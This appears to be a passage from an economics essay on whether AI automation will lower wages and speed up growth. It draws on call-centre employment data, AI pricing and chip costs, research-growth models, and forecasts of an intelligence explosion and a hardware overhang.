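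Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh fitted a model of this kind to economic data in 2024. In their results, wages rise, then fall, then stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek caution that the same historical data are compatible with very different final wages, so the low level is a weak forecast. The initial rise matters more for interpreting the evidence, because it means healthy wages during partial automation do not rule out a later fall.

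New kinds of work have partly offset automation in the past, and they could do so again for a while. Trammell and Korinek argue that this offset is limited because people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities. A machine with all of those abilities could do the new jobs too.

That leaves work that customers want a human to do. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this work the relational sector. In a June 2026 conversation with Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas argued that it could include far more than ballerinas and baristas. A doctor's job would belong to it if machines did all the paperwork and analysis but patients still paid extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them. In one of Imas's experiments, people bidding real money for a one-of-a-kind art print offered much more if the artist was a human than if it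 was an AI. When they learned there would be 500 copies, their offers for the human print dropped a lot, while offers for the AI print did not change. Imas takes this as a sign that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. Imas admits that nobody has yet measured how many jobs have this quality.

Trammell's central prediction is that such services will take a negligible share of spending. As machines made other goods cheap, people invented countless new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share. A Mongolian economist in the distant past might have expected people to have their fill of yogurt, yurts and horses and spend the rest of their money on singers. Trammell adds that people who never tire of what capital can provide will save more than others, and so may end up with most of the wealth.

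But this prediction is about labor's share, which can fall while wages rise. If the economy grew a hundredfold and labor's share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would still be ten times as high. So even if Trammell is right, people who provide human-only services could earn well above hardware cost.

### The evidence from jobs

Call centers are a good place to look for early effects because chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year decline. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT launched. Since then, call center jobs have stalled or declined while other office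 jobs have kept growing.

But figures from the Philippines, one of the industry's main centers, show job growth. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a November column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, cites the national industry association, which counted about 60,000 new contact center and business process workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also reports rapid growth in overseas call centers.

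Both could be right if companies are moving calls to cheaper countries while the total shrinks. Revelio's finding that the decline began in high-income countries fits this explanation, but its finding on middle-income countries fits less well, unless the Philippines is an exception. The association's count also includes business process work other than answering calls. Punongbayan notes that an industry total cannot isolate the effect of AI, because hiring might have been stronger without AI.

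Headcount is an indirect test of a prediction about pay. The closest evidence on pay in Revelio's data covers people in middle-income countries who leave call centers for other work. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success or software and data roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Many of these workers lose income, but their pay remains far above the cost of running a chatbot.

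Broader data show even less. Punongbayan cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment. A Stanford study from August found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, mostly because of weaker hiring, though the study does not present this as proof of cause. In a 2025 study of customer support, staff solved 15% more problems per hour with AI assistance, and inexperienced staff gained the most.

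On this evidence, AI is still a complement for most workers, and perhaps a substitute for some beginners. The wage argument is about minds that can do a whole job, and few people have competed with one. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but denies that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Patel argues that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity.

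### Whether the price of a copy falls to hardware cost

Even a mind that can do a whole job will not push wages down to the cost of its hardware if its owner can charge much more than that. In May 2026, the leading developers had more revenue per employee than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This is weak evidence of monopoly pricing, because these companies sell computation more than staff time, and computation is expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

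AI companies face strong competition on any ability that models have had for a while. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Companies can charge a premium for their newest models, but they would struggle to keep that advantage unless they kept improving them. Their market power would therefore do little to protect human workers whose jobs need only the abilities that models had a year ago.

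Scarce chips may protect them more. Patel remarked in June 2026 that an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Smarter models had made an hour of computing more valuable. Before this, the value of a unit of computing power had kept falling as computing power became more plentiful, and Trammell offered a pessimistic reading of Moore's law in which that value halves every 18 months. Epoch AI still found in November that demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

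The cost structure of data centers makes rents sensitive to such shortages. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Once the chips are in place, the owner is better off renting them out at almost any price above the operating cost than leaving them idle. Rents could fall far below the cost of replacing the chips in a glut, and can stay far above it in a shortage.

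Yet the price of getting a given result from AI is falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites findings that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, and others that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on a harder one. These prices can fall even while the rent on each chip rises, because better software and smaller models use less computing per answer.

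The price of a fixed AI ability can fall without lowering wages. Suppose a support worker earns $15 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a case, so each case costs $5 in labor. An AI that drafts replies for 50 cents a case cuts the worker's time to 15 minutes and the total cost to $4.25. If the AI's price then drops 13-fold, to about 4 cents, the total falls only to $3.79, because nearly all the remaining cost is human time. The worker now handles four cases an hour instead of three, and so may be worth more to the employer. The AI's price limits the wage only once the AI can also do the remaining 15 minutes of work. After that, a 13-fold yearly price decline would lower that limit very fast.

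### Whether growth keeps accelerating

The earlier equation for research needs one more exponent. Let the growth rate of technology, A, be

c × R^a / A^b

where R is research effort and b again measures how much harder ideas become to find. The exponent a describes how well researchers work in parallel. It is below one if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same experiment.

When software minds do the research, R depends on how much computing power the economy can afford, which rises with output and therefore with A. Putting A in place of R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(a − b), so growth speeds up only if a is larger than b. If a is 0.6, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 23% when b is 0.3, but cuts it by more than half when b is 1.8.

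Economists can estimate the ratio a/b more easily than a or b alone. Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates, which the table combines with their condition for an economy where machines also do part of the production. In such an economy, growth accelerates when a/b is larger than one minus capital's share of production. The required ratio falls as capital's share rises, because better technology then leads to more output, more capital and more research.

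| Field | Estimated a/b | Capital share needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | above 67% |
| Whole economy, adjusted for falling average ability of researchers | about 3/5 | above 40% |
| AI software | above 1 | none |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | none |

Capital's share is now roughly a third, so on the economy-wide estimates automated research alone would not be enough. The adjusted figure comes from Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that research has drawn in less able people as it has expanded. Copying avoids this problem because an owner can run many copies of the best researcher. The last two rows each cover a single field and leave out help from other industries, so their figures are probably too high.

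Trammell and Korinek also refer to a more general condition by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek, whose model lets both hardware and software improvements add to the number of effective researchers. A stripped-down case shows why the combination matters. If better chips and better software each multiply the number of researchers, and both fields draw on all of them, their two ratios add together. With a ratio of 0.6 in each field, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.2 and could. (Those ratios are made up for illustration.)

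Software might even be enough without new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, points out that chip factories would not slow such an explosion. The estimate for software is uncertain, though, because software researchers have also had more and more hardware for experiments. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* describes algorithms improving three- to fourfold a year while research labor grew 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. If labor produced most of that improvement, the returns to it look very good, but if hardware did, automating the labor would achieve much less. If the two inputs multiply together, as in the production function, labor's weight would have to be above roughly 60% to 70% for software progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, and nobody has measured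 that weight reliably.

### The case for bottlenecks

These predictions assume that more researchers keep producing more ideas. If each experiment has to wait for the result of the last, research may have a maximum speed that no number of copies can exceed. Automation would then speed research up to that maximum, after which growth would stay constant. Progress may also require information that only real economic activity generates, such as what people learn on the job, and even a million brilliant software researchers would run short of it. Finally, rapid progress could weaken the incentive to invent. A company recovers the cost of an invention while its product is still the best available, so it might not invest if it expected rivals to overtake it within weeks.

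Physical work is likely to lag behind digital work. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the physical side of science to advance less than the digital side by the end of the decade, although cheap digital research would give companies a strong incentive to remove the obstacles. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues more generally that predictions of runaway machine intelligence rest on growth assumptions that their defenders have not adequately supported. The estimates in the table range from a third to five, which gives that objection some support.

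Natural resources look like a weaker constraint for now. They receive less than 5% of income, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. In Trammell and Korinek's model with a 5% resource share and technology that improves by a steady 1% a year, full automation would raise long-run growth from 1.5% to 20%. Resources could become a tighter limit after a long period of very fast growth.

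A temporary burst is also possible when a is smaller than b. Trammell and Korinek assume the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. On that assumption, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. A few years of such growth could greatly speed up technological progress before harder problems slowed it down, and the burst might last long enough to automate the rest of production.

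Informed people disagree about how soon this could start. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarizes a November conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that this gap is not very large and that society needs a plan in either case. Their estimates concern what AI will be able to do, but much faster economic growth would also need factories and power stations.

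Economic statistics do not yet show a takeoff. The economist William Nordhaus proposed several signs of one, including rising growth and a sharply rising share of information technology in the capital stock. Trammell and Korinek report that neither sign appears when his analysis is updated to 2025. This is evidence against a broad acceleration already being under way, but much weaker evidence against one that begins inside AI research, which would produce little economic warning.

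### Why late software would make the change sudden

How abrupt the change would be depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. Shulman and Sandberg argued this in a talk in Munich, which Sandberg (2010) summarized in *Why early singularities are softer*.

If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as some project can afford a big enough computer. It will use nearly all the computing power its developers can get, leaving little for copies. The number of software minds can then grow only as fast as the supply of hardware.

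If software is the obstacle, there will be a hardware overhang, as described earlier, and copies can fill the existing machines at once. Sandberg thought the search for the missing insights could be slow and unpredictable, because 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten. In the research equation, that means a is well below one. A pessimist about software should therefore expect a late but very sharp transition, and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth. A sharp transition would also be more dangerous, because people would have little time to prepare and strong incentives to skimp on safety to be first.

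The shortage of chips in 2026 looks more like the hardware-limited case. Developers are buying all the computing power they can, so there would be no large idle stock to run a somewhat better model on. But if the missing piece is a new way of learning, its owners could outbid other users for chips already in use and, within days, switch them from answering chatbot queries to running software minds. If that discovery takes another five years and the stock of computing power keeps doubling every ten months, there would be 64 times as much of it to run them on.
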